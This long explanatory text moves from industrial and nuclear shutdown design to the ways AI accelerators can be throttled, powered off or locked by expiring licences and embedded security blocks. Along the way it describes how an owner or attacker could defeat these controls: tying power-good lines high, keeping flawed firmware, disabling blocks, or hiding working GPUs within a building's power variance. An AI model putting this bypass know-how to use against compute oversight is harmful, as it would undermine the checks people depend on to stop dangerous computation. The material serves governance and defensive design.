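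Public statements were firmer than the study. In a release from the U.S. Department of Transportation, the NASA engineer Michael Kirsch said his team had found no evidence that electronics had caused large accelerations. In a statement that WardsAuto printed, Toyota said it hoped the work would end "unsupported speculation" about a system it called well designed and well tested. The consultancy Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for outside experts to check how the conclusions were reached.

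Two software experts, Philip Koopman and Michael Barr, reached a different conclusion in a lawsuit against Toyota over a fatal crash. They testified for the plaintiffs that the throttle system had a defective safety architecture. The plaintiffs were Jean Bookout and the family of Barbara Schwarz, who had died, according to the caption of the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013).

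Barr later wrote, in a text reposted by Benjaminson (2014), that his team had found the malfunction NASA had looked for, and that no fail-safe reliably detected it. The software ran 24 tasks, small programs that take turns on the processor. According to Barr, one flipped bit in the operating system's memory could stop a single task while the others kept running. One task he identified as at risk both controlled the throttle and monitored the pedal, so if it stopped, throttle control and part of its protection would fail together.

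Barr also testified that the watchdog could not detect the death of an important task. A timer interrupt kept restarting the watchdog as long as interrupts worked, even if the task was dead. NASA had listed the watchdog and error-correcting memory among the protections, but Barr testified that the main processor's memory in the 2005 Camry had no error correction.

The jury found against Toyota, but its verdict does not establish that a task died in Bookout's car. According to Koopman (2014), 150 feet of skid marks implied that the throttle was open while she braked, but the cause cannot be determined from skid marks. NASA had noted that neither the car nor any diagnostic tool could capture the state of the software before such an event. Barr's tests on a vehicle showed that a dead task could keep the engine accelerating for 30 seconds without any fail-safe activating, though they did not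 show how often tasks die on the road.

NASA's study could not prove the software free of such faults. Criticism of the fail-safes is better supported, because a designer can see, without knowing the cause of a crash, that a watchdog serviced by a timer interrupt does not monitor the tasks.

### False trips and voting

Protection can also trip when nothing is wrong. These false trips cost money, so the PDS method counts lost production as well as failures to act (Lundteigen, 2007, *PDS method*).

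Adding a second channel that can stop the machine on its own roughly doubles the false trips. Requiring both channels to agree reduces them, but then a dangerous fault in either one blocks the shutdown. Two-out-of-three voting avoids most of this trade-off. Three channels monitor the same condition, and the machine stops if at least two of them trip, so one broken channel can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one.

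The table uses the earlier failure rate, yearly tests and a β of 5 per cent. The false-trip figures are based on the assumptions that each channel gives a false alarm once in ten years, a repair takes eight hours and 5 per cent of false alarms affect all channels at once.

| Arrangement | Probability of failure on demand | Average time between false trips |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 10 years |
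| Two channels, either can stop the machine | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | About 5 years |
| Two channels, both must agree | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | About 200 years |
| Three channels, two must agree | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | About 200 years |

Two-out-of-three voting is slightly worse at stopping the machine than two channels that can each stop it alone, but it causes false stops about forty times less often. Shared causes again limit the improvement, since without them two of the three channels would raise a false alarm together about once in 18,000 years.

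The advantage shrinks during repairs. If technicians remove one channel and the voter still requires two votes, both remaining channels must work. If they set the voter to act on a single vote, the protection is more dependable, but one false alarm will stop the machine. The voter itself can also fail, so it needs the same testing as the channels.

Some systems have no safe way to stop. An airliner cannot switch off its flight controls in the air, and a ventilator cannot shut down with a patient on it. A lockstep pair is not enough here, because the comparator detects that the two processors disagree but cannot identify which one is right, so it can only shut both down. With three processors, the voter can exclude the one that disagrees and the system keeps running. Toyota's graded fail-safe modes dealt with a milder form of the problem, since an engine that shuts off in fast traffic is also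 a hazard.

### A diverse backup for reactor protection

A nuclear reactor can shut down in seconds by dropping its control rods into the core, though the fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling long afterwards. Westinghouse plants in the United States hold the rods up with electric current that passes through two breakers in series. Opening either breaker drops the rods.

On 25 February 1983, the protection system at the Salem plant in New Jersey signalled a shutdown, but neither of the reactor's two breakers opened. The automatic signal cut the current to a coil in each breaker (de-energise to trip), which should have released a mechanism to open it, but the mechanism had stuck in both. The breakers had the same design and the same poor maintenance. Less than half a minute later, an operator shut the reactor down with the manual switch, which also energised a second coil in each breaker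 that forced it open. The breakers had failed in the same way three days earlier, but nobody had noticed because an operator had tripped the reactor at almost the same moment as the automatic signal.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a rule in 1984 requiring equipment diverse from the normal trip system. In pressurised-water reactors such as Salem, this equipment must start emergency feedwater and stop the turbine if the rods fail to drop. Reactors from some other makers also need a second, diverse way to insert the rods.

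Digital protection systems made the problem harder. A plant may have four channels with separate sensors, cabinets and power supplies, but if all four run the same program, one programming mistake can make them all fail at once. The beta-factor model is little help because nobody has a credible figure for how often that happens.

Since 1993 the commission's policy has therefore required applicants to assume, for each accident in the plant's safety analysis, that a common-cause failure has disabled the digital system. If that would defeat a safety function, the plant needs a diverse means of performing the same function or a different function that adequately protects the public. The applicant must document why the same failure is unlikely to disable this diverse means. In 2023 the commission relaxed the policy to let applicants use risk analysis to justify measures other than diversity.

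The policy allows the backup to be an ordinary system of sufficient quality, even if it does not meet the full standard for safety equipment, because a simpler device that fails for different reasons is more useful than another excellent copy of the digital system. The control room must also have displays and manual controls, independent of the digital system, for the critical safety functions. Commission guidance calls for these controls to connect downstream of the digital system's outputs, so that an operator's command reaches the pumps and breakers without passing through software that may have failed.

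## What can already stop or slow an AI accelerator

If the danger from a data-centre GPU lies in what it computes, its safe state is to stop computing. Accelerator makers have mostly focused on protecting the hardware, with circuits and programs that keep it from overheating or overloading its power supply. Some of these can slow the chip, and a few can stop it.

### Temperature limits on the chip

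An NVIDIA GPU can report its temperature as a margin, the number of degrees left before software starts to slow it down. The margin shrinks as the chip heats up, and below zero it turns negative. In the product brief for the card version of its H100, a data-centre GPU, NVIDIA gives three thresholds:

| Margin | Reaction |
|---|---|
| 0 °C | Software starts to lower the clock speed |
| −2 °C | Hardware halves the clock speed |
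| −5 °C | Hardware shuts the GPU down |

A printout from another GPU model, which a user posted in May 2026 in the forum thread *Support in understanding temperature semantics of RTX 6000 ADA Generation*, shows how these margins correspond to actual temperatures. The GPU was at 44 °C with a margin of 47, so software would intervene at 91 °C. The hardware slowdown on that model is also at a margin of −2, or 93 °C, and the shutdown is at −7, or 98 °C.

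The slowdown comes first because it usually makes the shutdown unnecessary. Most of a busy chip's heat comes from transistors switching, and this part follows a simple rule:

**switching power ∝ clock frequency × voltage²**

Suppose a card draws 350 watts, 280 for switching and 70 lost to leakage whether or not the chip is working. Halving the clock at the same voltage reduces the switching power to 140 watts and the total to 210. The chip then cools down and keeps running at half speed.

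Only the shutdown turns the accelerator off, and heat is its only listed trigger. NVIDIA calls it a hardware shutdown, but its table gives the temperature threshold without describing the circuit. The shutdown could work without code, as a thermal fuse does, or it could rely on firmware.

### Throttling for heat and power

Administrators query and control NVIDIA's GPUs through a management library called NVML. One of its reference pages, NVIDIA's *NvmlClocksEventReasons*, lists the reasons why a GPU may be running below its highest clock speed. These are the ones that concern heat and power:

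| Reason | Trigger | Effect on the core clock |
|---|---|---|
| Software thermal slowdown | The GPU or its memory reaches its maximum operating temperature | Lowered as far as necessary |
| Software power cap | The GPU reaches the power limit currently set | Lowered as far as necessary |
| Hardware thermal slowdown | The temperature is too high | Cut by a factor of 2 or more |
| Hardware power brake | A signal from outside, for example from the server's power supply | Cut by a factor of 2 or more |

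A fifth flag, "hardware slowdown", comes on for either of the last two reasons, or when the GPU draws too much power and a circuit NVIDIA calls Fast Trigger protection reduces the clocks. The flag sometimes also appears during an ordinary change of clock speed, so it does not prove that anything is wrong.

The power brake can slow a GPU unexpectedly. Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support article about a server with H100 GPUs, lists an active power brake as a possible cause of an unexplained drop in performance. In its sample log, the temperature flag is off and the power brake flag is on, so the cause lies outside the GPU. This is the data-centre version of a false trip, and it gives operators a reason to want the power brake disabled.

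Halving a GPU's core clock speed is a weak way to prevent a computation. A 30-day training run would still finish in 60 days if the core clock limits its speed, and sooner if the GPU spends much of its time waiting for memory or the network. The slowdown can also spread to other GPUs, because NVIDIA lets administrators group GPUs so that they all run at the speed of the slowest member.

The operator can change some of these limits easily. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2024) lists a software call that sets the power limit, so an administrator who can lower the limit can also raise it, within the range the card allows. For the hardware slowdowns, the guide refers only to calls that read the temperature, its thresholds and the power draw, which suggests that ordinary programs cannot change those thresholds. Neither NVIDIA document explains whether firmware on the GPU can.

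AMD's GPUs also throttle, lowering their clock speed to stay within power and thermal limits, according to AMD's *GPU violations*. On the MI300X, AMD's counterpart to the H100, a counter reports the share of time that the GPU spent throttled. A thermal reading of 50 per cent means that the GPU ran at reduced clocks for half of the sampling period, but it doesn't show how far the clocks fell. Finding the cause takes more work, because AMD's management software has no single call that returns the reasons for throttling. The software company Modular therefore leaves the list of reasons empty for AMD GPUs in its own tools.

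### Emergency signals at the module's connector

The wiring around the chip is easier to examine for accelerators that follow a shared standard. The Open Compute Project's *OAI-OAM Base Specification r2.0 v0.75*, which a group of data-centre companies and chipmakers released in March 2023, describes a module of up to 1,000 watts that plugs into a common baseboard, often alongside seven others. The contributors include AMD, Intel and Meta but not NVIDIA, so the specification does not show how NVIDIA's GPUs work inside.

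Four of the signals between the module and the baseboard can slow or stop the accelerator, or report that it is stopping:

| Signal | Direction | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| PWRBRK# | Into the module | Emergency power reduction |
| PWRRDT# (two lines) | Into the module | Normal power or one of three levels of reduction |
| THERMTRIP# | Out of the module | Reports catastrophic overheating |
| HOST_PWRGD | Into the module | Enables the module's voltage regulators |

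PWRBRK# is the same kind of power brake that NVIDIA lists. The two PWRRDT# lines give finer control. The module runs at normal power when both lines are high and reduces power as far as it can when both are low. The specification lets manufacturers choose the size of each step, so level 2 may reduce power by a different amount in each product.

These signals exist because an accelerator's power draw can jump faster than a management program can respond. In the specification's example, a module may draw twice its rated power for up to 20 microseconds and 1.5 times for up to 5 milliseconds. Eight 1,000-watt modules that peaked together would draw 16 kilowatts. A program that read the power once a second would probably miss the peak.

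The "#" in PWRRDT# means that a low voltage activates these lines, and the specification describes high as their default. If the module itself holds them high, a cut wire leaves the accelerator at full power, which is the opposite of de-energise to trip. That is reasonable for a circuit that protects a power supply, since a loose contact should not halve the accelerator's speed.

The baseboard raises HOST_PWRGD to 3.3 volts once all the supply voltages are stable. The module's regulators need this signal to run, so losing it should switch the accelerator off. It is the closest equivalent in the specification to a safe-torque-off input, and someone with access to the board could bypass it in the same way, by connecting the line permanently to 3.3 volts.

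If the module overheats catastrophically, it should turn off all of its own power supplies and pull THERMTRIP# low. The baseboard should then stop the clocks it sends to the module, stop driving the module's inputs and cut its incoming power. The module keeps the signal low until the baseboard has switched the power off and on again. This latch is harder to clear than the one-shot trip on a Texas Instruments C2000, which a program can normally clear with a single write. But the operator owns the baseboard and can usually cycle the power remotely.

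### The board's management controller

Most servers contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer with its own processor, firmware and network connection. It keeps running when the main processors are off, so administrators can use it to restart a machine that has crashed. Under the Open Compute Project's specification, the BMC can read the accelerator's sensors, set and clear thresholds for error reports, and install new firmware. It can also read the accelerator's registers and memory through a debugging port. The project's *OCP GPU Accelerator Management Interfaces* also applies standard protocols of this kind to separate GPU cards.

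A management controller can stop an accelerator automatically. Intel's *Power Specification* covers a small accelerator card built around a reprogrammable chip rather than a GPU. Intel advises developers to stay within the card's power specification because the board's management controller may otherwise shut off the power.

This kind of shutdown doesn't depend on the program running on the accelerator, but it does depend on the controller working and its firmware responding correctly. The controller's temperature readings are also coarse. The Open Compute Project recommends that reported temperatures be accurate to within 3 °C, which is the entire gap between hardware slowdown and shutdown on the H100. A controller that relies on such readings is therefore useful as a backup to the chip's own limits, but it would not replace them well.

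A more basic problem with using the BMC as an outside party's off-switch is that the shutdown order would pass through a computer the operator controls. The operator administers the BMC, chooses its passwords and can usually replace its firmware.

### What signed firmware guarantees

A modern GPU contains small processors in addition to the thousands of arithmetic units that run AI models. On NVIDIA's recent GPUs, one of these small processors is the GPU System Processor (GSP), which takes over start-up and management work from the driver on the host computer. The GSP runs its own firmware, and NVIDIA's command-line tool can display the firmware version. Ordinary programs could not reach a throttle or off-switch in this firmware, provided that the operator could not replace the firmware.

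Signing the firmware is meant to prevent that. The manufacturer computes a short digital fingerprint of the firmware and signs it with a private key. The chip holds the matching public key, or a fingerprint of it, in memory that nobody can rewrite. Each time the chip starts, a small program that also can't be changed checks the signature and blocks firmware that fails. The Open Compute Project's specification requires this check for all replaceable code, as well as protection against an attacker who swaps the firmware after the chip checks it but before it runs.

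A signature alone does not stop someone from installing an old firmware version with a known flaw, since the manufacturer signed that version too. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a minimum version number in a counter that can only go up. According to an NVIDIA document quoted in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), a separate device on the H100 NVL checks the firmware before the GPU is allowed to start from it, and also provides rollback protection.

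Petrie points out that this still lets an owner keep using a flawed version. Suppose a chip's counter stands at 5, version 6 contains a flaw that lets users bypass a restriction, and version 7 repairs it. The chip will accept version 6 until someone raises the counter to 7, so an owner who wants to keep the flaw can decline the update indefinitely. Petrie therefore suggests that chips report the counter's value in a signed message, so that an outsider can check whether the chip still accepts old versions.

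Signing also proves only where the firmware came from. Correctly signed firmware can contain mistakes, and anyone who steals the manufacturer's key, or persuades an employee to misuse it, can sign whatever they like. Nor does the signature cover settings that the firmware accepts from the operator. For example, if the firmware takes its power limit from the host computer, the host can raise that limit as well as lower it.

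The Open Compute Project's specification says each module should keep a second copy of its firmware, the previous version known to work, and a pin on the connector can force the module to start in recovery mode. This lets a module recover from a failed update, but it may also offer a way back to a flawed older version if the counter still permits that version. The specification also requires either an authorised cryptographic token or physical access to use debugging functions that can rewrite memory or change what a program does next. This stops a hacker on the network who has no token, but an engineer at the server may be able to use those functions without one.

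Researchers disagree about how well the H100's protection would hold up. Petrie reads NVIDIA's documentation as implying that the chip already has the most important features for enforcing a licence, a signed permission to do a limited amount of work. He concedes that public information is limited and that physical attacks remain possible, but thinks they would be hard to repeat across thousands of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider the H100's rollback protection probably too weak and expect that new chips could be needed. Much of the disagreement arises because Scher and Thiergart assume the opponent is a government with ample resources, for which expensive laboratory equipment is not much of an obstacle.

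A limit in a GPU's signed firmware needs code to run every time it acts, but the customer may be unable to change it. It still lacks configuration independence, because the manufacturer can change it in the next release. In a microcontroller, by contrast, the trip circuit usually has run-time independence but takes its settings from the customer's program.

### One fault in an NVIDIA IGX Orin

NVIDIA also makes an AI computer for places where a fault can hurt someone, such as factories and operating theatres. The IGX Orin Developer Kit divides the work among four computers, which NVIDIA's *Software Safety Components* describes:

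| Part | What it runs | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Main processors | Linux | The customer's application |
| Functional safety island, on the same chip | A safety-certified operating system | Monitors the main chip |
| Safety microcontroller, a separate Infineon AURIX | A safety-certified operating system | Monitors the whole platform |
| Management controller | Linux | Resets and reprograms the safety microcontroller |

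Suppose the computer guides a robot arm, and the application notices that its camera has sent the same picture for half a second. The application passes an error code to a function in NVIDIA's error library. The library passes the code to a driver in the Linux kernel, which sends it across the chip to the safety island. NVIDIA supplies a demonstration program that lets developers send such an error manually.

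The safety island's firmware classifies the error by severity. If the error is critical, the firmware activates the SOC_SAFESTATE pin, which runs to the safety microcontroller, and sends the details over a serial link. The microcontroller then takes what NVIDIA calls appropriate action, which the robot's designer has to define. A sensible choice would be to remove the drive's safe-torque-off voltages, braking the arm first if it is moving fast.

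The fault passes through an application, a library, a driver and two sets of firmware before anything happens to the arm. None of these has run-time independence, and if the main processors hang, they cannot report the frozen camera. The protection comes from having several separate computers. The safety island can still check for faults when Linux has crashed, and the microcontroller is a different chip from a different manufacturer, so the two are less likely to fail from the same cause. The microcontroller can also use the AURIX family's hardware monitors and trip circuits, if the designer configures them.

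The microcontroller also passes an administrator's requests from the management controller to the main chip, including requests to switch the machine on, put it into recovery mode or reset it. But the management controller can reset the microcontroller or load a new program into it. Anyone who takes control of the management controller may therefore be able to replace the program that makes the final decision, unless the microcontroller has its own protection against that.

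A data-centre H100 normally has no comparable path to a safe state. IGX Orin needs one because a robot or a medical device can injure someone when its computer fails. A GPU in a rack does not move anything, and a fault in it mostly costs money, so the H100's slowdown circuits are designed to protect the chip and the power supply while letting work continue wherever possible.

Both designs depend on an operator who wants the protection to work, and neither was meant to withstand one determined to keep the machine running. The power limit is an adjustable setting, someone on the premises can unlock the debugging functions, and the management controller takes commands from its administrator. These choices make sense for equipment that people have to repair, and are weaknesses only when the operator is the person to be stopped.

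### Cutting the power

The simplest way to stop an accelerator is to cut its power. An administrator can tell the management controller to turn the server off, which also removes the main power from its accelerators. This takes seconds and works from anywhere, but it depends on firmware. Some racks have power strips with outlets that an administrator can switch over the network, but these also contain firmware. Unplugging the server involves no code, but many servers have two or more power supplies, so all of the power cables have to come out.

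Further upstream, circuit breakers protect the wiring. In a common small breaker, a long overload heats a metal strip until it bends and releases the contacts, while a short circuit makes an electromagnet release them at once. Like a thermal fuse, such a breaker has both run-time and configuration independence. Larger breakers often have electronic trip units with adjustable settings. Both kinds respond to excess current, but an accelerator draws no more current for a dangerous computation than for a harmless one, so someone has to open the breaker deliberately to stop a computation.

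Opening the breaker for the grid supply does not stop the computers in a typical data centre, because backup batteries take over immediately and backup generators start within seconds or minutes. Some computer rooms have an emergency power-off button, intended mainly for fires and electrical accidents, which disconnects the equipment from the batteries as well. The button stops every computer on the same circuits, and pressing it by accident can cause a costly outage.

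In a report written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, Scher and Thiergart treat unplugging chips as an emergency measure under an international agreement. A country could show that its chips are not training a forbidden model by showing that they have no power, which an outsider can check without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart do not recommend this as a normal arrangement, since the chips might be doing valuable work or supporting critical services.

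An inspector can check that a whole data centre is off by looking at how much power it draws from the grid. The inspector also has to know what generators and batteries are on site, because these could power the chips without registering on the grid meter. Thermal imaging is another check, because a computing chip gives off heat whatever its power source.

How much a meter can prove depends on what else is plugged in. Scher and Thiergart put the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts for each GPU with its share of the server. A hall with 10,000 of them would draw 13 megawatts, and its shutdown would be obvious. But suppose the building also houses ordinary servers that draw 5 megawatts, and that this figure varies by 10 per cent from hour to hour. The variation is half a megawatt, enough to hide about 380 working GPUs:

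**hidden GPUs = 500 kilowatts ÷ 1.3 kilowatts ≈ 385**

This is one reason to keep AI chips in their own buildings. The other is that shutting down a mixed data centre also cuts off customers who have nothing to do with AI.

Operators can instead unplug only the AI servers, and inspectors can confirm this in person or by camera. Scher and Thiergart note that AI chips need racks, cooling and network equipment, so there are many visible ways to show that they are out of use, such as stacking them on a table. Removing the chips is stronger evidence than a dark indicator light and takes longer to undo than a software setting. If the AI and ordinary servers have clearly different needs for power or cooling, an inspector may not have to enter the hall.

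An unplugged cable can easily be plugged back in, and nothing in the cable prevents this, so a single inspection is weak evidence that chips will stay off. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore requires continuous checks. If its verification body cannot be confident that a set of chips is not doing prohibited work, the chips must be powered off, and inspectors or another approved method must keep confirming that they stay off. Inspectors can then detect a reconnected cable.

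## Chips that stop unless permission is renewed

Inspectors can check that a cable is still unplugged only if they know where the chips are, and some chips disappear on the way to their buyer. In one US case, prosecutors accuse two people of sending hundreds of H100s to China without export permits. According to The Decoder's *Two face trial for exporting Nvidia AI chips*, the papers for one $28.4 million shipment listed a recipient in Singapore whom US officials could not find.

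Several researchers have proposed accelerators that would run only while the owner kept renewing a licence and would stop without a command if the licence lapsed.

### Why a stop command can fail

A stop command has to reach the chip, and the chip or its operator has to carry it out. Neither is a problem when a company runs a model in known data centres and complies with the law. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not separate them from its other users, so it disabled the models for everyone, which required no special circuit in any chip.

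The owner of a smuggled accelerator can keep it off the internet and in a room that blocks radio signals. As Mondaq points out, shutting down a device on a customer's premises also depends on the customer not modifying it to block the command. A chip that stops only on command keeps working if nobody sends the command or the owner blocks it.

A licence that expires is a form of de-energise to trip. An owner who blocks all messages also blocks the renewals, so the chip stops. The issuer doesn't need to know where the chip is, or even that it was stolen, as long as the thief cannot get new licences.

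The price is a delay, because the chip keeps running until its current licence is used up:

**time until the chip stops = work left on the licence ÷ work done per hour**

If a busy chip uses up a licence in 12 hours and the issuer stops renewing at a random moment, the chip runs for another 6 hours on average and 12 at most. Longer licences lengthen this delay, but with shorter ones a brief network failure can stop a legitimate data centre. A delay of three days is acceptable if the aim is to prevent a training run that takes months, but far too long if a program already running on the chip can do its damage in an hour.

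### The CNAS security module

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip has valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules require one, an up-to-date operating licence for that chip. If either check fails, the module would block the chip.

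The chip would then not run until the repaired version was installed, so an owner could no longer keep using a flawed version by declining to update.

Much of the necessary technology exists in some form. CNAS cites iPhones, which block unauthorised apps, and Google's data centres, which check remotely that their chips have not been compromised. AI chips have some, but not all, of the necessary parts. The hard part is protecting the module from the chip's owner, because manufacturers do not usually design commercial security chips to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access.

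The protection a chip needs depends on how its owner behaves. CNAS distinguishes settings where the owner mostly cooperates, cheats in secret or attacks the chip openly. If inspectors visit occasionally, permanent marks left by tampering may be enough to deter an owner who cheats in secret, because that owner wants to avoid discovery. Such marks do not deter an owner who openly breaks the rules, so the chip itself would have to resist the attack. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build adequate protection.

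The module is hardware, but much of the proposal depends on firmware. Any limit finer than on or off, such as a cap on the size of a training run, would be in the firmware that the module checks. The module also requires a licence only if it is set to do so. CNAS suggests starting with a firmware update that adds an early form of licence to exported chips, then making the hardware more secure in later generations.

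### Licensing through a firmware update

Petrie's firmware-based design from 2024 is a detailed version of that early stage. The licence is a small file containing the ID of the chip it is for, the number of clock cycles it permits and a serial number. A regulator signs the file with a private key. The example licence permits 10¹⁵ cycles, or just under eight days on a chip running at 1.5 GHz.

When the chip starts, it first checks that its firmware is genuine. The firmware then looks in the chip's memory for a licence. The licence must name this chip, have a higher serial number than any licence used before, grant a reasonable allowance of cycles (not a negative one, for example), and carry a valid signature from the regulator. If the licence passes, the firmware records the serial number as used and adds the cycles to a meter, which counts down while the chip works. When the meter reaches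 zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

If a licence allows a set number of clock cycles, the chip does not need a trustworthy source for the date. An expiry date would work only if the owner could not set the chip's clock back. Any AI chip can count its own cycles. Many have several clocks, so the firmware could compare their counts and discard the remaining allowance if they are inconsistent.

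The design needs signed firmware with rollback protection and memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Petrie thinks the H100 has such memory, but it is unclear how much of it is free. The safest place to record used licences is in electronic fuses, tiny links that the chip can change once and never restore. Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip has 100 spare fuses and uses one for each licence, it could start a new licence every 18 days on average over a five-year life. A chip that loses power also loses what remains of its current licence, so restarts use up the fuses faster.

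If a chip has no suitable memory, it could instead output a random number each time it starts and accept only a licence that contains this number. This also prevents owners from stockpiling licences for a time when the regulator stops issuing them. With chips that rely on memory, the regulator would have to require signed proof from each chip that it had used its old licences before issuing more.

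Like other limits in signed firmware, this one has neither run-time nor configuration independence. The licence check and the regulator's public key are both part of the firmware, so the manufacturer could replace the key or remove the check in the next release.

Petrie cites the restrictions on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA added to some GPUs in 2021 as a precedent. He expects licensing to be simpler because the chip does not have to detect what kind of work it is doing. But in March of that year, NVIDIA published a test driver that accidentally removed the restriction from one model. A similar mistake could disable a licence check that depends on replaceable code.

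### One renewal in an embedded security block

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes moving the check from firmware into fixed circuits and repeating it thousands of times across the chip. Each copy, called a security block, does a small job that the chip cannot work without. One block might add numbers, and another might be a switch that sends a data packet left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1.

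A renewal begins when each block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce. The randomness comes from a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates whose timing varies slightly and unpredictably. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks and passes them to its owner, who forwards them to the authoriser, which might be a regulator. If the authoriser approves, it signs each nonce with its private key and returns the results as licences.

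The chip then delivers each licence to the block that requested it. The block checks the signature against a public key built into the wiring and confirms that the licence matches the nonce it sent. If both checks pass, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance. Every operation it performs subtracts one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working and the rest of the chip can no longer compute properly.

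An old licence can't be reused, because the block has a new nonce for each renewal. The firmware and cables that carry the messages don't have to be trusted, because if they lose or alter a licence, the block receives nothing valid and its allowance keeps falling.

On paper, this off-switch has both kinds of independence, because the security block executes no instructions and has no register in which a program could turn the check off or change the key. The block starts with an allowance of zero after power-on, so the chip cannot compute until a licence arrives, whereas an AURIX microcontroller starts with nearly all of its alarm reactions disabled.

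The allowance counts operations, not days, so an idle chip keeps its remaining allowance as long as it has power. An owner could collect licences while relations with the authoriser were good and use them months later. The amount of work would still be limited, and a power cut would erase any unused allowance, but the authoriser could not assume that a chip was harmless because its last licence was old.

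### What the blocks cost

Most of a block consists of the circuit that checks signatures. Petrie cites a compact design with about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. The H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would add:

**10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5 per cent**

This figure is a share of the transistors, and the share of the silicon area could differ somewhat. A small circuit checks signatures slowly, but that hardly matters if it checks them only twice a day. The extra silicon is cheap. The engineering would probably cost more, since designers would have to fit thousands of blocks into an already crowded layout without slowing the data paths around them.

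More blocks also mean more data to send. Petrie estimates that a chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces. At 16 bytes each, 1,000 blocks need 16 kilobytes, close to that estimate, but 10,000 blocks need 160 kilobytes. With 10,000 blocks per chip, a data centre with 100,000 chips would send out 16 gigabytes at each renewal, and two renewals a day would require the authoriser to produce about 23,000 signatures per second. Computers can do this, but a data centre that keeps its network isolated for security would have to let a large amount of random-looking data out of the building, and its owner could not easily check that none of it was secret.

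A nonce protects against reuse only if it never repeats, and Petrie works out how likely a new one is to match an old licence. The calculation contains a slip. It assumes 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with two licences a day for five years:

**1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10¹² licences**

Petrie gives 36 × 10¹², ten times too many, although that would be about right for 10,000 blocks per chip. The conclusion holds either way, because there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible nonces, so the chance of a match is about 10⁻²⁶ with the smaller figure and 10⁻²⁵ with the larger. Even if 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips drew a new nonce every second for five years, the chance of even one match with an old licence would be about one in six million. These estimates assume that the nonces are truly random. A faulty or manipulated oscillator could produce a much smaller range,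 so Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness in each block.

### What an attacker would have to defeat

Petrie designed the blocks mainly to resist a secret project with a billion dollars and expert engineers that tries to unlock 10,000 chips or more. The blocks would still serve their purpose if someone unlocked one chip in a laboratory. Resisting a government that attacks the chips openly is a more ambitious goal, since the government may know of weaknesses in the cryptography or have people inside the chip's manufacturer.

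Attackers might look for computations that avoid the blocks, disturb the circuits electrically while they check a licence, or alter them physically. Petrie's main defence is repetition. Suppose an attacker can disable one block without damaging the logic around it 99.9 per cent of the time. If the chip needs every one of its 10,000 blocks, the attack succeeds on:

**0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.000045, or about one chip in 22,000**

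With a single check, the same attacker would unlock 999 chips out of 1,000.

The arithmetic depends on what happens when a block stays locked. Petrie writes in one place that the attacker has to get past every block and in another that a majority would be enough. Suppose the designer keeps the same number of blocks but divides the chip into 100 parts that can work separately, each with 100 blocks. The attacker then unlocks any given part with a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. A failed attempt ruins only that part, so on average about 90 of the 100 parts end up working, and most of the protection is lost.

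Repeating the block also doesn't protect against a weakness that all the copies share. If someone steals the authoriser's private key, breaks the signature method or finds a mistake in the block's logic, 10,000 copies are no better than one. Petrie proposes the traditional remedy for such common-cause failures, which is to put several different designs on the same chip.

One variant identifies each request by a block number and a counter instead of a random number. It stores the counter in memory that can be written only once, and daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 bits of it. Another variant uses secret keys shared by the block and the authoriser, because quantum computers might one day break the public-key method. These keys must be stored on the chip, where an attacker might extract them, so each block should have a different key.

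A third variant uses no cryptography. The block and the authoriser share a list of 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must contain the 50 bits that the block specifies. Every licence reveals part of the list, so an eavesdropper could know half of it after 100 licences, which Petrie expects to last about five years.

### How one faulty block can spoil a good chip

A chip that an attacker can use only by defeating every block is also a chip that its rightful owner can use only if every block works. If each of 10,000 blocks has the same small chance of being faulty, the share of chips with at least one bad block is:

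**1 − (1 − chance of a faulty block)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰**

| Chance that a given block is faulty | Chips with at least one faulty block |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% |

One in a million is a plausible rate for manufacturing defects. An H100 measures about 8 square centimetres, so blocks that take up 0.5 per cent of it cover 0.04 square centimetres. Assuming 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 0.4 per cent of chips would have a defect in a block. Losing one expensive chip in 250 is a real cost, but it would not rule out the design.

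Blocks can also fail in service. If each block had a failure rate of 0.001 FIT, a chip with 10,000 blocks would fail from this cause at a rate of 10 FIT, and a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose one about every six weeks. Large data centres already lose accelerators to ordinary faults much more often.

Petrie expects chipmakers to manage defects with the techniques they use for other circuits, such as dividing a chip into many identical parts and selling it with a few of them switched off. In the example with 100 separate parts, one faulty block would disable 1 per cent of the chip instead of all of it. But the same arrangement let the attacker keep 90 per cent of the chip, because a chip that can run without its faulty blocks can also run without the blocks an attacker has failed to unlock. Voting between safety channels involves a similar compromise between false trips and failures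 to act.

A repair must not create a way around the check. If a factory setting could bypass a faulty block and leave the logic it controls running, an attacker who gained access to that setting could bypass every such block. The setting therefore has to switch off that logic along with the block.

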